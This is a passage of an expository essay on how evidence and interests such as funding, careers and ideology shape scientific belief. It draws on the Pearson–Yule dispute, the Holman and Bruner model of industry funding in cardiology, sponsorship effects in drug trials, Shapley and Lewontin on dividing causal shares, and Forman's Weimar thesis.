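Evidence and interest thus explain different things about the table of brothers. Both the tetrachoric coefficient and Q are positive whenever ad is greater than bc, so the counts explain why both men would report a positive association rather than none. If MacKenzie is right, eugenics explains why Pearson would report 0.59 rather than 0.69.

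MacKenzie accepts that his account leaves much unexplained. It does not explain why Pearson became a eugenicist. Supporters of eugenics came disproportionately from the professional middle class, and Pearson's background makes his choice understandable, but other people with similar backgrounds did not support the movement. MacKenzie later stressed that eugenics explains only this difference between Pearson's statistics and Yule's, not everything about Pearson's. Pearson's reasoning also does not explain what his staff worked on, since he could direct their research whether or not they shared his aims.

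Ylikoski discusses a 1990 objection by the philosopher Alan Chalmers. Chalmers thought MacKenzie had found social interests in Pearson's intentions but not in the statistics themselves, and so had not shown that such interests can shape the content of sound scientific work. Statistics was useful to eugenicists and the professional middle class, but another group could have used the same methods for its own ends.

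Ylikoski answers that Chalmers has misunderstood MacKenzie's aim, which was to show that social interests played a significant part in the origin of results that are not false or fabricated by present standards. On Ylikoski's reading, MacKenzie was not trying to show that a technique stays tied to its creator's interests permanently, or that certain techniques always serve certain groups. Apart from this, Ylikoski finds little disagreement between Chalmers and MacKenzie about the history.

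Chalmers seems right that eugenics does not explain why the tetrachoric formula follows from its assumptions, or why psychologists with no interest in eugenics still use it. An explanation of its survival would have to cite what later users found it good for. But Pearson's commitment to eugenics can explain why he developed the measure when he did, even if it left no trace in the mathematics. MacKenzie's conclusion is therefore modest. The case mainly explains which problem a statistician chose and what he counted as a good solution, so it is weak support for the claim that interests decide which results scientists accept as true.

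### When the method fails

The method needs a clear alternative. "Why did the field accept B?" could mean why it accepted B rather than A, why it accepted B rather than waiting, or why it did so in the sixth year rather than the tenth. Ylikoski complains that sociologists often leave the alternative unstated, sometimes because they are not sure what they are trying to explain. "Did the researchers follow the evidence or the money?" is no clearer, because a researcher can follow both and the question does not specify what she did as a result.

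Even alternatives that exclude each other may have too little in common to be usefully contrasted. It makes no sense to ask why Gregor Mendel entered a pea-growing contest in 1890 rather than never having been born. Philosophers have tried to say how similar the two possible histories must be, and Ylikoski thinks nobody has improved much on Peter Lipton's vague condition that they should be largely similar.

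The cause needs a clear alternative as well. If a historian asks what the blight researchers would have done without the insecticide company's grants, she might imagine them with no new money or with equally generous grants for soil research. Perhaps they would have drifted towards insects in the first case and stayed with soil in the second, so anyone who says the grants made the difference has to say which alternative she means. Likewise, without eugenics, Pearson might have had no political cause, or a different one that also required comparisons between kinds of data.

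A second difficulty is that two cases may differ in several ways. Lipton proposed explaining a contrast by a difference between the two causal histories, which resembles John Stuart Mill's method of comparing a case where something happens with a similar case where it does not. If the laboratory that accepted B had company money, a younger staff and better nets, the historian cannot tell from the comparison which of these mattered. Ylikoski's requirement of a mechanism helps, because she can look for signs of how each difference had its effect. She might find a letter in which the director worries about losing the grant, or a notebook in which a sceptic accepts B after checking the nets. But sometimes every candidate has a plausible mechanism and none has left a record.

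The counterfactual test can also mislead when a second cause would have produced the same result without the first. In an old philosophical example, George sets out across a desert. One enemy has poisoned his water, and another, unaware of this, has made a hole in the can. The water leaks out before George needs a drink, and he dies of thirst. Without the hole, the poison would have killed him. Now suppose that the netting trials persuaded the blight researchers to accept B in the fourth year. Without the trials, the field would still have accepted B by the sixth year, because the company was about to buy the main journal and would have pushed B through.

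Ylikoski's solution is to specify the outcome more closely. The hole, not the poison, explains why George died of thirst. An explanation of why he died on the journey at all has to cite both and say how they were related. In the same way, the trials explain why the researchers came to believe B on the strength of the netting results, but to explain why B had won by the sixth year, the historian has to mention the company's plan too. This works when she can tell which cause actually operated. When causes produce an effect only together, there is a further problem of how to divide the credit between them.

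Chance is harder to deal with because Ylikoski requires a mechanism that ensures the outcome. He rejects theories on which a factor explains an outcome merely by making it more likely. If a process is truly random, he accepts that nothing explains why it turned out one way rather than the other, although we may still be able to explain the probabilities. A factor that contributes to an outcome without ensuring it gives only a partial explanation. By this standard, most evidence-based and interest-based explanations in the history of science are partial, since a grant seldom guarantees that a laboratory will change direction and a good experiment seldom guarantees that its readers will change their minds.

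Finally, there may be no comparable case. A whole field has only one history, and researchers in different countries may read the same journals and apply to the same funders. A historian can sometimes compare the field with itself at an earlier date, as MacKenzie did with Pearson, or find a few people who did not get the money. If she can do neither, she has to rely on letters, diaries and notebooks.

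## How money and careers change what a field believes

A historian should look for different evidence in those papers depending on how she thinks the insecticide company's grants influenced the blight research. A laboratory director could have realized that studying insects would bring in more money than studying soil, or she could have judged the netting trials too kindly without noticing it. The grants could also have changed who stayed in the field without changing anyone's opinions.

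### Deliberate calculation

In the simplest mechanism, a scientist considers what she wants and chooses the work most likely to get it. Andrew Pickering's history of particle physics provides a well-known example. Between 1974 and 1976, most physicists in the field came to favour the "charm" account of some newly found particles over a rival account called "colour". Pickering agrees that new data contributed to this, but he thinks supporters of colour could have interpreted the data differently. In Ylikoski's reconstruction of the rest of the explanation, each physicist had built up particular skills and equipment and wanted problems to use them on. Charm supplied such problems and tools for solving them, while colour had little connection with what most physicists were already doing.

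Pickering argues that physicists chose to work on charm because it suited them, not that they believed in it for that reason. Results in favour of charm then appeared steadily, while hardly anyone was producing results for its rival, colour. Onlookers also assumed that people who worked on charm thought it was true. The field's acceptance of charm was therefore partly a side effect of many separate career decisions, whether or not the physicists foresaw it.

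Careers can also slow a change down. Nigel Gilbert studied researchers who tracked meteors by radar, and found that groups avoided topics on which another group already had a lead, because repeating someone else's result earns little credit. New topics opened up often, but usually students and recent arrivals took them up. Established researchers seldom did, because their equipment, contacts and reputations were tied to their old topics. A historian who finds that older blight researchers kept studying soil therefore need not conclude that they were ignoring the trials.

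People who deliberately weigh their own interests tend to leave documents, such as a letter comparing two grants or minutes of a strategy meeting. When they want to conceal something, a historian also has to look for gaps in the record. ProMarket gives the example of the drug company Merck, which sponsored trials of its painkiller Vioxx and hid that the drug raised patients' risk of stroke or heart attack. In such cases, the evidence may be a trial that enrolled patients but was never published in a journal.

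### Motivated reasoning

In motivated reasoning, a scientist's desire for a particular conclusion unconsciously affects how she weighs evidence. Suppose the laboratory director, who has two assistants to pay, reads one trial that favours theory B and another that counts against it. She accepts the first after glancing at the summary, but she asks about the mesh, the weather and the technicians' training in the second. All her questions are sensible, and she sincerely concludes that B has the better evidence.

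The director's diary will not help much, because she will have written that the evidence persuaded her. Ylikoski cites the philosopher Ronald Giere's remark that people, including scientists, are very poor at telling apart the things that influence their judgements. A historian can instead check, as with the landowner's pathologist, whether the director was as demanding of welcome results as of unwelcome ones, and can compare the numbers in her papers with the conclusions she drew from them. Neither check is decisive, because a director who had good independent grounds for B would also be right to examine a contrary result more closely, and a conclusion that goes beyond the numbers might be deliberate salesmanship.

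### Filtering by a patron

In the two mechanisms so far, a person's interest changes their own work. Pearson's interest in eugenics could also change his staff's work, because he could direct their research. Like Francis Galton before him, he led the only unit in Britain that then worked on statistical theory, so a statistician who wanted a career there would do work that eugenics needed, even if he cared only about mathematical puzzles.

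Ylikoski calls it intentional filtering when a patron controls other people's circumstances to suit the patron's own goals. The patron's interests then explain work by people who do not share those interests. To show that this happened, a historian needs the patron's files more than the researchers' diaries. The historian would look for proposals the patron rejected, contracts that ended early, and what the successful applicants had in common before they applied.

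Ian Hacking (1999), in *The Social Construction of What*, applies a similar idea to a much larger patron, the American military. He distinguishes the content of a science (its answers) from its form (the questions that make sense at a given time and the methods for settling them). He expects that pacifists who asked the same questions as military researchers would have got the same answers, but they might never have asked those questions. For example, anyone who measures the speed of light today with enough skill and equipment will get about 186,000 miles per second, but people didn't have to ask how fast light travels, since it seems to arrive instantly to the naked eye.

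Hacking's main military example is the laser. During the Second World War, scientists worked intensively on microwaves for radar. The US Department of Defense later paid for all the research on the maser, the laser's microwave forerunner, and for the first two programmes to build a laser. In the three years after the first laser worked, the department spent a further 100 million dollars, at 1985 prices. Physicists could have studied countless other aspects of molecules, and Hacking thinks the laser's success drew attention away from some of them for a long time. In another of his examples, arms manufacturers and branches of the armed services measured the accuracy of missiles in different ways, which ranked the same missiles differently. They eventually agreed on a set of measures, and engineers then designed missiles to do well on them.

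Hacking rejects the idea that anyone in the military planned which questions physicists would find natural. The generals wanted weapons, the physicists wanted to do physics, and the form of the science changed as a side effect. Ylikoski accepts this as a legitimate pattern of explanation but complains that the alternative to what happened is unclear. Budgets show who paid for the laser, but not what physicists would have been asking by 1990 if hospitals had provided the money. Hacking himself points out that molecular biology, perhaps the greatest success of the period, began with very little money.

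### Filtering without a patron

Circumstances can favour one kind of work even if nobody intends it. Suppose a netting experiment takes one season, a soil experiment takes four years, and doctoral students have three years to finish. Most students will choose to study insects. Twenty years later, most professors of blight will have trained on insects, although no one wanted this or changed their mind.

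Ylikoski finds this mechanism, which he calls non-intentional filtering, behind MacKenzie's claim that eugenics suited the British professional middle class. In MacKenzie's account, doctors and civil servants took up eugenics without working out which ideology would benefit them most. They had the education needed to develop eugenic ideas, and ranking people by merit would have seemed natural to them because they had taken school exams since childhood. Once they had joined the movement, they reshaped it in ways that made it more attractive to others like them. Leaving also became harder, because people who switch ideologies lose credibility.

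Explanations of this kind are easy to invent, and Ylikoski considers MacKenzie's explanation weak because it does not say which other ideologies eugenics beat. Natural selection operates on particular competing variants, and without knowing the rivals of eugenics, we cannot rule out that it succeeded by luck. As with underdetermination, the relevant rivals are the ones that were actually available, and an interest can explain a choice only if it favours one of these over the others.

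This mechanism shows up in statistics about a field's members. A historian would want to know who entered the field, who left, and what both groups believed at the time. If the proportion of insect theorists rose from a fifth to four fifths while hardly anyone switched, she should explain why people came and went rather than why individuals changed their minds.

### The cycle of credibility

A scientist who publishes a useful result gains a reputation. Her reputation brings grants, instruments and able students, and she uses these to produce more results. The sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar called this the cycle of credibility, after noticing how often the scientists in a laboratory they studied talked about investments, risks and returns. A young researcher starts with a professor's support, usually money and letters of recommendation, and works in the professor's laboratory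 in return. If she does very well, she gets her own laboratory and supports other researchers in the same way.

Ylikoski stresses that the cycle is not a theory of what scientists want. Reputation, like money, helps with nearly any goal, so scientists have to keep the cycle going whether they want the truth, a Nobel Prize or a better salary.

The cycle is also not purely social, because the people who use a scientist's results are her colleagues. They cannot check everything they use, and a faulty result can waste years of their work, so they want to know whether a source is reliable. According to Ylikoski, they consider whether she is competent, whether she is honest, and whether citing her will persuade other people. The first two considerations give scientists a selfish reason to do careful work. The third can favour a famous name over a better argument, and it allows early success to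 lead to more success.

Citations, grants and appointments are well documented, but the records are hard to interpret. If insect researchers gained citations first and grants afterwards, it might be because their results were good, or because a few influential people said they were. To tell which, someone would have to check whether colleagues who used the results also replicated them.

### A biased field without a biased person

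*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner 2017) combines a patron's filtering with the cycle of credibility. It begins with a medical disaster. In the 1970s many cardiologists thought that drugs which suppressed irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned in 1979 that the drugs could make the irregularity worse, and his group judged them by whether patients survived. Others, notably Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle, measured whether the heartbeat became more regular. This took days or weeks, while a survival study took years and cost far more.

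Drug companies looking for academic partners went to researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. They arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs, where one speaker called measuring deaths "unreasonably expensive". When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who kept to the favoured method published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on advisory panels, and during the 1980s even researchers without company money adopted the method. In 1989 a large randomised trial reported that patients who took the drugs were much more likely to die. Estimates of deaths from the drugs start in the tens of thousands.

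Morganroth's papers from before and after he worked with industry recommend the same methods. Holman and Bruner conclude that the companies paid him because he already held these views, rather than paying him to adopt them.

A sceptic might still suspect that the money biased researchers' thinking, so Holman and Bruner built a computer model in which it cannot. Twenty simulated researchers choose between two treatments. Treatment A succeeds 50% of the time and treatment B, the company's product, 45%. In each round, every researcher runs 50 to 100 tests of the treatment she thinks is better, depending on how productive she is. She then revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with.

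The researchers do not all count the same outcomes as successes. The model represents this by giving each researcher her own success rates for A and B, drawn from bell curves centred on the true rates. The wider the curves, the more the researchers' methods differ, and some of these methods make B look better than A. Now and then a researcher leaves, and a newcomer arrives and learns her method from an existing member. A member who does twice as many tests is twice as likely to be the teacher.

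The company funds anyone whose method shows B succeeding more than 48% of the time. The funding lets them run more tests, 20 or 100 more per round in the main simulations, but doesn't change what they believe or report. Suppose that four of the nineteen possible teachers are funded, and that everyone would run 75 tests without funding. With 100 extra tests each, the four run 700 of the 1,825 tests in a round, so the chance that a newcomer learns a company-friendly method rises from 21% to 38%. Those newcomers may then get funding themselves.

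Even without a company, the simulated researchers were less likely to settle on the better treatment when their methods differed more. Company money reduced their chances further, and more money had a larger effect. When all the researchers used the same method, the money had no effect because the company could not select researchers by their method.

Holman and Bruner then added a public agency to their model. The agency funds anyone who runs at least 75 tests a round, so a researcher who manages 60 alone but 80 with company money also qualifies for a public grant. This amplified the company's choice of researchers and made the field less reliable. The agency helped only if it ignored company-funded work when judging applicants. Several researchers in the heart-drug case also had public grants.

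The model proves that selection alone can bias a field, but not that selection was the main cause of bias in cardiology. The simulated researchers take one another's results at face value, whereas Lown's group openly disputed the rival method. That method was also quick and cheap, so it might have spread without any company's support, just as netting experiments would spread among students short of time. Knowing how the method fared where companies had no product to sell would help separate the companies' influence from the method's practical advantages.

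### Who pays for drug trials

Medicine has the best evidence on sponsorship, because trials are numerous and similar in design, and their reports usually name the funder. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, these papers cover more than 8,000 trials. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 60 of every 100 other studies were favourable, about 76 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would be.

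The review covers literature only up to February 2015, but it remains the standard reference. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning trials, still cites its finding that company studies were 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). A newer count, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the 303 trials that industry alone funded, and in 80% of the 106 that it funded jointly with others. These figures are weaker evidence about sponsorship than they appear, because both groups had company money and doctors probably cite successful treatments more often.

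Lundh and colleagues could not explain the difference by the usual checks for bias, such as whether patients and doctors knew who was getting the drug, so the company trials were apparently not careless. WONCA's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that 19 of the papers had measured the size of treatment effects, but their results varied too much in form and content to combine. The review therefore shows that company studies come out favourably more often, but not how much they exaggerate treatment effects. An innocent explanation also needs to be ruled out, which is that companies may sponsor trials mainly of drugs they have good reason to think will work.

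Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, ruled out much of this by comparing double-blind randomised trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics that tested the same pairs of drugs but had different sponsors. One pair was Prozac and Effexor, which Wyeth made. ScienceBlog reports that Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three others. These numbers are small, but the pattern held across her data. Oostrom says in Health Tech World's *Bias found when drug manufacturers fund clinical trials* that removing the effect of sponsorship would halve the advantage that sponsored drugs showed over the others in their trials.

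Differences in dose, length and patients' characteristics did not account for much of this. Selective publication of trials mattered more, and Oostrom suggests that registering trials in advance may overcome the problem. This is filtering again, but of results instead of people. Even if every trial were honest and every doctor followed the published evidence, the company's interest could still determine which trials the doctors could read. It would then be correct to explain the doctors' beliefs by the evidence they had, and to explain why they had that evidence by the company's interest.

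There are also signs of motivated reasoning or deliberate spin. In six of the papers that Lundh and colleagues reviewed, conclusions agreed with results less often in company studies than in others (a ratio of 0.83, with an interval of 0.70 to 0.98). The clearest case concerns animal experiments on statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports larger benefits in the independent studies. Yet 18 of 19 company studies reached conclusions in favour of the drug, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones, though that gap could just about be chance. One possible reason for the companies' more modest results is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials loses money if it misjudges the drug, so an interest in profit can favour accuracy at that stage and exaggeration at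 the next.

Personal payments are harder to interpret. Pacific Standard's *The Other Money Problem in Drug Trials* describes work by Rosa Ahn, Salomeh Keyhani and colleagues, who found that more than half of the lead investigators in drug trials had financial ties to the industry. Trials led by investigators with such ties were more likely to report positive results, even after controlling for who funded the trial. The payments may have swayed the investigators, or the companies may have hired people who were already enthusiastic. Comparing what each investigator wrote before and after the first payment, as Holman and Bruner did for Morganroth, would help distinguish these explanations.

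Some studies find no sponsorship effect, but this can be because they include too few trials to detect one. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* examined 67 trials of bacteria and related supplements in infant formula and found no significant link between funding and conclusions. However, 32 of its 40 company-funded trials were positive, compared with 7 of the 11 trials with declared independent funding. Company-funded trials were thus 1.26 times as likely to be positive, which is close to the figures in the larger review. With only 11 independent trials, the study could not have detected an effect of the usual size.

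### When self-interest serves the truth

None of this shows that science would be better off without self-interest. The philosophers David Hull and Philip Kitcher argue that scientists who pursue credit can produce knowledge as a side effect. Hull's *Science as a Process* (1988) starts from scientists' desire for recognition. Ylikoski thinks this doesn't explain why scientists want recognition from their rivals in particular. He thinks the cycle of credibility does explain it, because their rivals' trust brings them resources.

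In *The Advancement of Science* (1993), Kitcher argues that the desire for credit can improve how scientists divide up their work. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten scientists can use either of two methods. The first has a 60% chance of solving their problem and the second a 30% chance, however many people use it, and luck decides which user of a successful method gets the credit. If all ten use the first method, the field has a 60% chance of an answer. But a scientist who wants credit has a 6% chance of it if she stays with that method and a 30% chance if she switches. Others follow her until seven are using the first method and three the second, at which point nobody gains by switching. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the field's chance of an answer is then 72%.

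Gilbert's meteor researchers, who avoided crowded topics, behaved roughly like this. But the argument depends on scientists earning credit by solving the problem. If a sponsor also rewards them for using the second method, whether or not it works, the same calculation can lead too many of them to choose it. Kitcher wrote that a community can make "good epistemic use of the grubbiest motives". Holman and Bruner present their model as the inverse, in which a community's arrangements lead blameless people astray. The two positions are compatible, and together they suggest that a field's reliability depends less on its members' motives than on what its institutions reward.

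The philosopher David Papineau draws a similar conclusion about the strong programme. As Kusch explains, Papineau contrasts two views of what makes a belief justified. On the view he calls Cartesian, the believer needs good reasons that she can consciously examine, so science is embarrassed if historians find political interests in the reasoning of great scientists. On the other view, a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, one that yields mostly true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands how it works. Social causes then discredit science only if they make the process as a whole unreliable. Papineau thinks they would if they were the only causes at work, but that the sociologists' case studies do not show that they were.

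Kusch objects that an appeal to reliability cannot block the sociologists' relativism. Reliability is also difficult to assess in practice, because it requires a way to check a process's results that does not depend on the process. Cardiologists could count deaths, but many fields have no comparable check. The assessment also depends on which process one examines and over what period. Cardiology was unreliable about these drugs for most of a decade, but over a longer period it was reliable enough to discover its mistake.

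Ylikoski warns of two fallacies. One is to treat the benefits of a belief as support for it. Theory B may bring grants, students and a new building to a laboratory, but none of these bears on whether insects carry the blight. Hardly anyone would commit this fallacy openly, but it is easier to commit on behalf of a whole field, by citing its growth and funding as signs that its ideas are correct. Growth and funding can be such signs if funders reward results that others have checked, but the support for the ideas then comes from the checking.

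The other fallacy is to infer that if professional interests explain what scientists did, evidence had no influence on them. Whether it did depends on the interests, since a scientist whose reputation would suffer from a false result has a professional interest in responding to evidence. Company money helps to explain why so many cardiologists measured heartbeats instead of deaths, but many of the researchers the companies had funded later helped lead the trial that showed the drugs were killing people.

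## Why the shares of evidence and interest may not add up

When evidence and interests both change a field, sometimes neither accounts for a definite share of the change, even if a historian knows exactly what each would have done without the other. People who say that a field changed "mostly because of the evidence" or "mostly because of the money" assume that such shares exist. So even if we accept that company money and survival data both affected cardiology, we may not be able to say which mattered more.

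### Four invented countries

Suppose that four countries have identical communities of blight researchers. The netting results reach only two of the countries, and the insecticide company offers grants in only two, so that one country gets both and one gets neither. Six years later, a historian counts how many researchers use netted plots, which she calls method B:

| | No grants | Grants |
|---|---|---|
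| No netting results | 10% | 25% |
| Netting results | 30% | 80% |

She wants to explain why 80% use B in the country that got both and only 10% use it in the country that got neither, a difference of 70 percentage points.

One way to measure a cause's contribution is to take the cause away. Without the results, the country with both would have reached 25%, so the results made a difference of 55 points. Without the grants it would have reached 30%, so the grants made a difference of 50. These add up to 105 points, although the whole rise was only 70. Another way is to start with neither cause and add one. The results alone add 20 points and the grants alone add 15, which makes 35, or half of the rise. Evidence therefore accounts for 79% of the rise on the first measure and 29% on the second, even though both calculations are correct.

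The order of events can also mislead her. If the results arrive before the grants, they raise the figure from 10% to 30%, and the grants then raise it to 80%, so the change seems mostly due to money. If the grants arrive first, they raise it from 10% to 25%, and the results then raise it to 80%, so the same change seems mostly due to evidence.

The shares don't add up because many researchers needed both the results and a grant. Of the 70 in every 100 researchers who switched to netted plots, 20 would have done so for the results alone and 15 for the grants alone. If neither results nor grants ever put anybody off netted plots, at least 35 of the 70 needed both to switch. One of them may have thought nets pointless until she read the results, and been unable to afford them until she got a grant. In her case, the question of whether she followed the evidence or the money has no answer.

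In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint venture's earnings among its partners. Each partner's share is the average of what that partner adds on joining, taken over every order in which the partners could join. The netting results add 20 points if they come first and 55 if they come after the grants, so their share is 37.5. The grants add 15 if they come first and 50 if they come second, so their share is 32.5. These shares do add up to 70, and Shapley proved that no other rule meets a short list of reasonable conditions, such as giving nothing to a partner who never adds anything.

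But these are conditions for dividing a total sensibly, and no fact about the blight researchers makes 37.5 the right figure. The rule gives each cause half of the 35 points that required both. Someone who split those points in proportion to what each cause does alone would give evidence 40 points and money 30. Either division is a convention. Courts may need one because they have to decide how much each defendant pays, but historians don't have to produce a figure. In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld considers whether courts could set those amounts by comparing causes, and he begins with the several things people can mean by calling one cause more important than another.

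### When shares exist

Shares are well defined when the effects of the causes add. Suppose the country with both had reached 45% instead of 80%. The results would add 20 points with or without the grants, and the grants would add 15 points with or without the results. Evidence would account for 57% of the rise by any of the methods above.

At the other extreme, either cause would have been enough. The table compares the three cases, giving the percentage using B with neither cause, with the results alone, with the grants alone, and with both:

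| Percentage using B | Rise | Results: added alone / lost if removed | Grants: added alone / lost if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 25, 45 | 35 | 20 / 20 | 15 / 15 |
| 10, 30, 25, 80 | 70 | 20 / 55 | 15 / 50 |
| 10, 80, 80, 80 | 70 | 70 / 0 | 70 / 0 |

Philosophers call the case in the bottom row overdetermination. Supporters of B are right that the field would have changed without the money, and critics are right that it would have changed without the evidence. If each camp concludes that the other's cause did nothing, their conclusions together leave the change without a cause. As with the traveller in the desert, the historian can look for the mechanism that actually operated, and may find that most laboratories bought their nets before the grants opened.

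Shapley's rule gives each cause 35 points in this case. It would also give each 35 points if neither had any effect alone (10, 10, 10, 80). But if a government banned the company's grants, the ban would change nothing in the first case and undo the whole rise in the second. The even split does not show this difference, which is what the government most needs to know.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the general argument about genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006). If two men build a wall and both lay bricks, we can count how many each laid. But suppose that one man lays all the bricks while his partner prepares the mortar. Working out their shares of the job from the quantities of brick and mortar in the wall would be absurd. Lewontin thinks it just as absurd to divide a man's height into inches from his genes and inches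 from his environment. He blames the old quarrel over nature and nurture on confusing the task of finding which of two alternative causes produced something with the task of dividing one result between causes that worked together.

Statisticians often try to avoid the problem by explaining variation instead. They ask, for example, how much of the difference between people's heights goes with differences in their genes. Lewontin replies that this is a different question, and that the answer depends on which people are in the sample. Suppose a survey covers only countries that had the company's grants, half of which also had the netting results. Use of B would vary between 25% and 80%, and a statistician would attribute all the variation to evidence. In a survey of countries that all had the results, half of them with grants, she would attribute it all to money, even though blight researchers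 respond to evidence and money in the same way in both surveys. This is a serious problem in studying real fields, where most laboratories apply to the same few funders. Money then varies little between laboratories, so it will seem unimportant even if the field depends heavily on it.

Lewontin allows that the method works when causes add, but he complains that people are far too quick to assume that they do. For example, they may find little interaction in one population and infer that there is little anywhere.

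Elliott Sober's *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010, first published in 1988) starts with a case in which the contributions of two causes can be separated. A particle accelerates because of both gravity and electricity. One law gives the gravitational force from the masses, another gives the electrical force from the charges, and both forces are measured in the same unit, so a physicist can say which was larger. The answer also depends only on that particle and its surroundings, while a statistical analysis of height depends on who else is in the population. Historians have no law for calculating the persuasive force of a netting trial by itself, in a unit that also measures the influence of grants.

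### When money buys evidence

The invented countries get their evidence and money separately, but in a real field, money often pays for the evidence, and good evidence often attracts more money.

Suppose that the country where use of B is 80% has netting results only because the company paid for the trials. If the historian removes the money, the results go too, and use of B falls to 10%, so money accounts for all 70 points. If a public research station would have run the same trials anyway, removing the money lowers use by only 50 points. Now suppose that the company offered its grants only because an early trial had impressed it. Removing the evidence then removes the grants too, so evidence accounts for all 70 points. When an early trial attracts a grant that pays for a larger trial, a historian could credit the whole rise to either cause, depending on which she removes first. Historians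 of alignment research face the same difficulty with ChatGPT, which gave researchers new behaviour to study and also drew money into AI.

Lewontin describes a chain of this kind in which body chemistry affects skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and discrimination lowers income. A statistical analysis would show only that income is heritable, and a reader might never suspect that employers played a part. Similarly, a historian who counted how many blight researchers cited the trials might miss the company's role.

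She could also make the opposite mistake, because paying for a trial does not determine its result. If the netted plots had sickened, the trial the company paid for would have produced evidence against theory B, provided the company let the researchers publish it. Although the money explains why there was a result to read, the insects help explain why it favoured B.

### Solomon's decision vectors

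The philosopher Miriam Solomon has tried to list and weigh all the influences on scientists' choices between theories. In *Social Empiricism* (2001), she calls them decision vectors because, unlike "bias", the term doesn't imply that an influence is good or bad. Rolin and Wray (2008) explain in *Social Empiricism and Science Policy* that empirical vectors lead scientists to prefer theories with some empirical success, for instance because the data are vivid. The non-empirical vectors include competitiveness, peer pressure and deference to authority, but also simplicity and elegance, so they cover much more than money, status and power.

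Solomon evaluates whole communities and places few demands on individual scientists. While a question is open, she wants empirical vectors to favour each theory in proportion to its successes, and non-empirical vectors to favour the successful theories equally, so that somebody keeps working on each. She approves of a consensus only if one theory has all the available empirical successes.

*It Isn't The Thought That Counts* summarises Solomon's example of a good consensus, the acceptance of plate tectonics in the 1960s. Alfred Wegener had proposed decades earlier that continents drift. Geologists who agreed with him had often worked in the southern hemisphere, where he had found some of his best evidence. Harold Jeffreys, who argued against drift, impressed many of Wegener's opponents with his prestige and mathematics. Then magnetic measurements of volcanic rocks and the sea floor provided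 strong new evidence. Specialists in ancient magnetism tended to accept drift first, then oceanographers and seismologists, and finally geologists who studied the continents. People were most readily convinced by data they had produced themselves or had seen in a striking display at a conference. Some holdouts had published results that seemed to count against drift. Solomon concludes that the theory's empirical successes were necessary for the consensus but not sufficient.

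This conclusion is about what would have happened without the successes, and it does not require shares, although weighing the vectors does require something like shares. Solomon lists the vectors on each side and adds them up, giving them roughly equal weight. Statisticians have found that equal weights often predict outcomes nearly as well as the best possible weights, as long as the factors are relevant and overlap to some extent. But the overlap that helps a tally predict which theory a community will favour also makes it a poor guide to how much each factor contributed to that choice, because overlapping factors can stand in for one another, as in overdetermination.

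A tally also assumes that the effects of the factors add up. A geologist might go to one of the conferences and see eminent colleagues present new data in a vivid display. The colleagues' eminence, the data and the display might count as three vectors in favour of drift. Yet the display would not have persuaded her without the data, and she might never have looked at data from another speciality without the display. Because the data and the display worked together, it makes no sense to count them separately.

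Rolin and Wray doubt that the officials who fund science could identify the vectors, which they would have to do before balancing them. The historian Naomi Oreskes objects in *The Devil is in the (historical) details* that plate tectonics did not meet Solomon's standard for consensus, and that arguably no theory ever has. If so, the standard cannot help historians identify the cases in which evidence alone produced the consensus.

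### Weimar culture and quantum theory

Solomon thinks another consensus depended much more on non-empirical vectors. In the late 1920s most physicists accepted the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that the theory gives only probabilities for individual atomic events because nothing fully determines them. Following the philosopher James Cushing, she cites the authority of the physicists in Copenhagen, the weakness of an early rival, and the intellectual climate of Germany between the wars.

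The historian Paul Forman drew attention to that climate in *Weimar Culture, Causality, and Quantum Theory, 1918–1927* (1971). After Germany lost the First World War, many educated people in the early Weimar Republic turned against reason, materialism and mechanism. Oswald Spengler's popular *The Decline of the West* set destiny against causality, the principle that the present state of things fixes what happens next. Forman argues that physicists, whose public standing had fallen, first adopted this language in talks to general audiences and then changed their physics to match. This explanation is interest-based if they hoped to regain their prestige. But they might also have absorbed the ideas around them without hoping to gain anything, and Forman's critics can answer the two versions differently.

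His most important evidence is the dates. He finds that scientists began giving up causality in 1919, starting with the Viennese physicist Franz Exner and the mathematician Hermann Weyl. Walter Schottky, Walther Nernst and others followed in 1921, and Erwin Schrödinger later. Quantum mechanics, the theory that seemed to rule out causality, appeared only in 1925, so it cannot explain why they gave it up.

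However, problems in the older quantum theory might explain physicists' doubts about causality. Since 1913 physicists had used Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons jump between orbits, but the model gave no cause for the timing of a jump. By the early 1920s it had also failed to predict the spectrum of helium. In a 1980 reply to Forman, John Hendry argued that physicists had reasons within physics to doubt causality.

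A historian who wants to separate the effect of Weimar culture from that of the crisis in quantum theory needs to study people who experienced one without the other. Physicists abroad knew about the crisis but did not live in Weimar Germany. In 1919 the British physicist Charles Galton Darwin wrote, in an unpublished paper, that physicists might as a last resort have to endow electrons with free will. In 1924 Bohr, working in Copenhagen with a Dutch and an American colleague, proposed that atoms conserve energy only on average. So the crisis could lead physicists to consider such ideas even if they had not lived through Germany's defeat. These are only a few people, though, and Bohr had close ties to Germany. A better test would compare, across countries, the share of physicists who knew the problems well and gave up causality before 1925, out of all those who knew the problems well.

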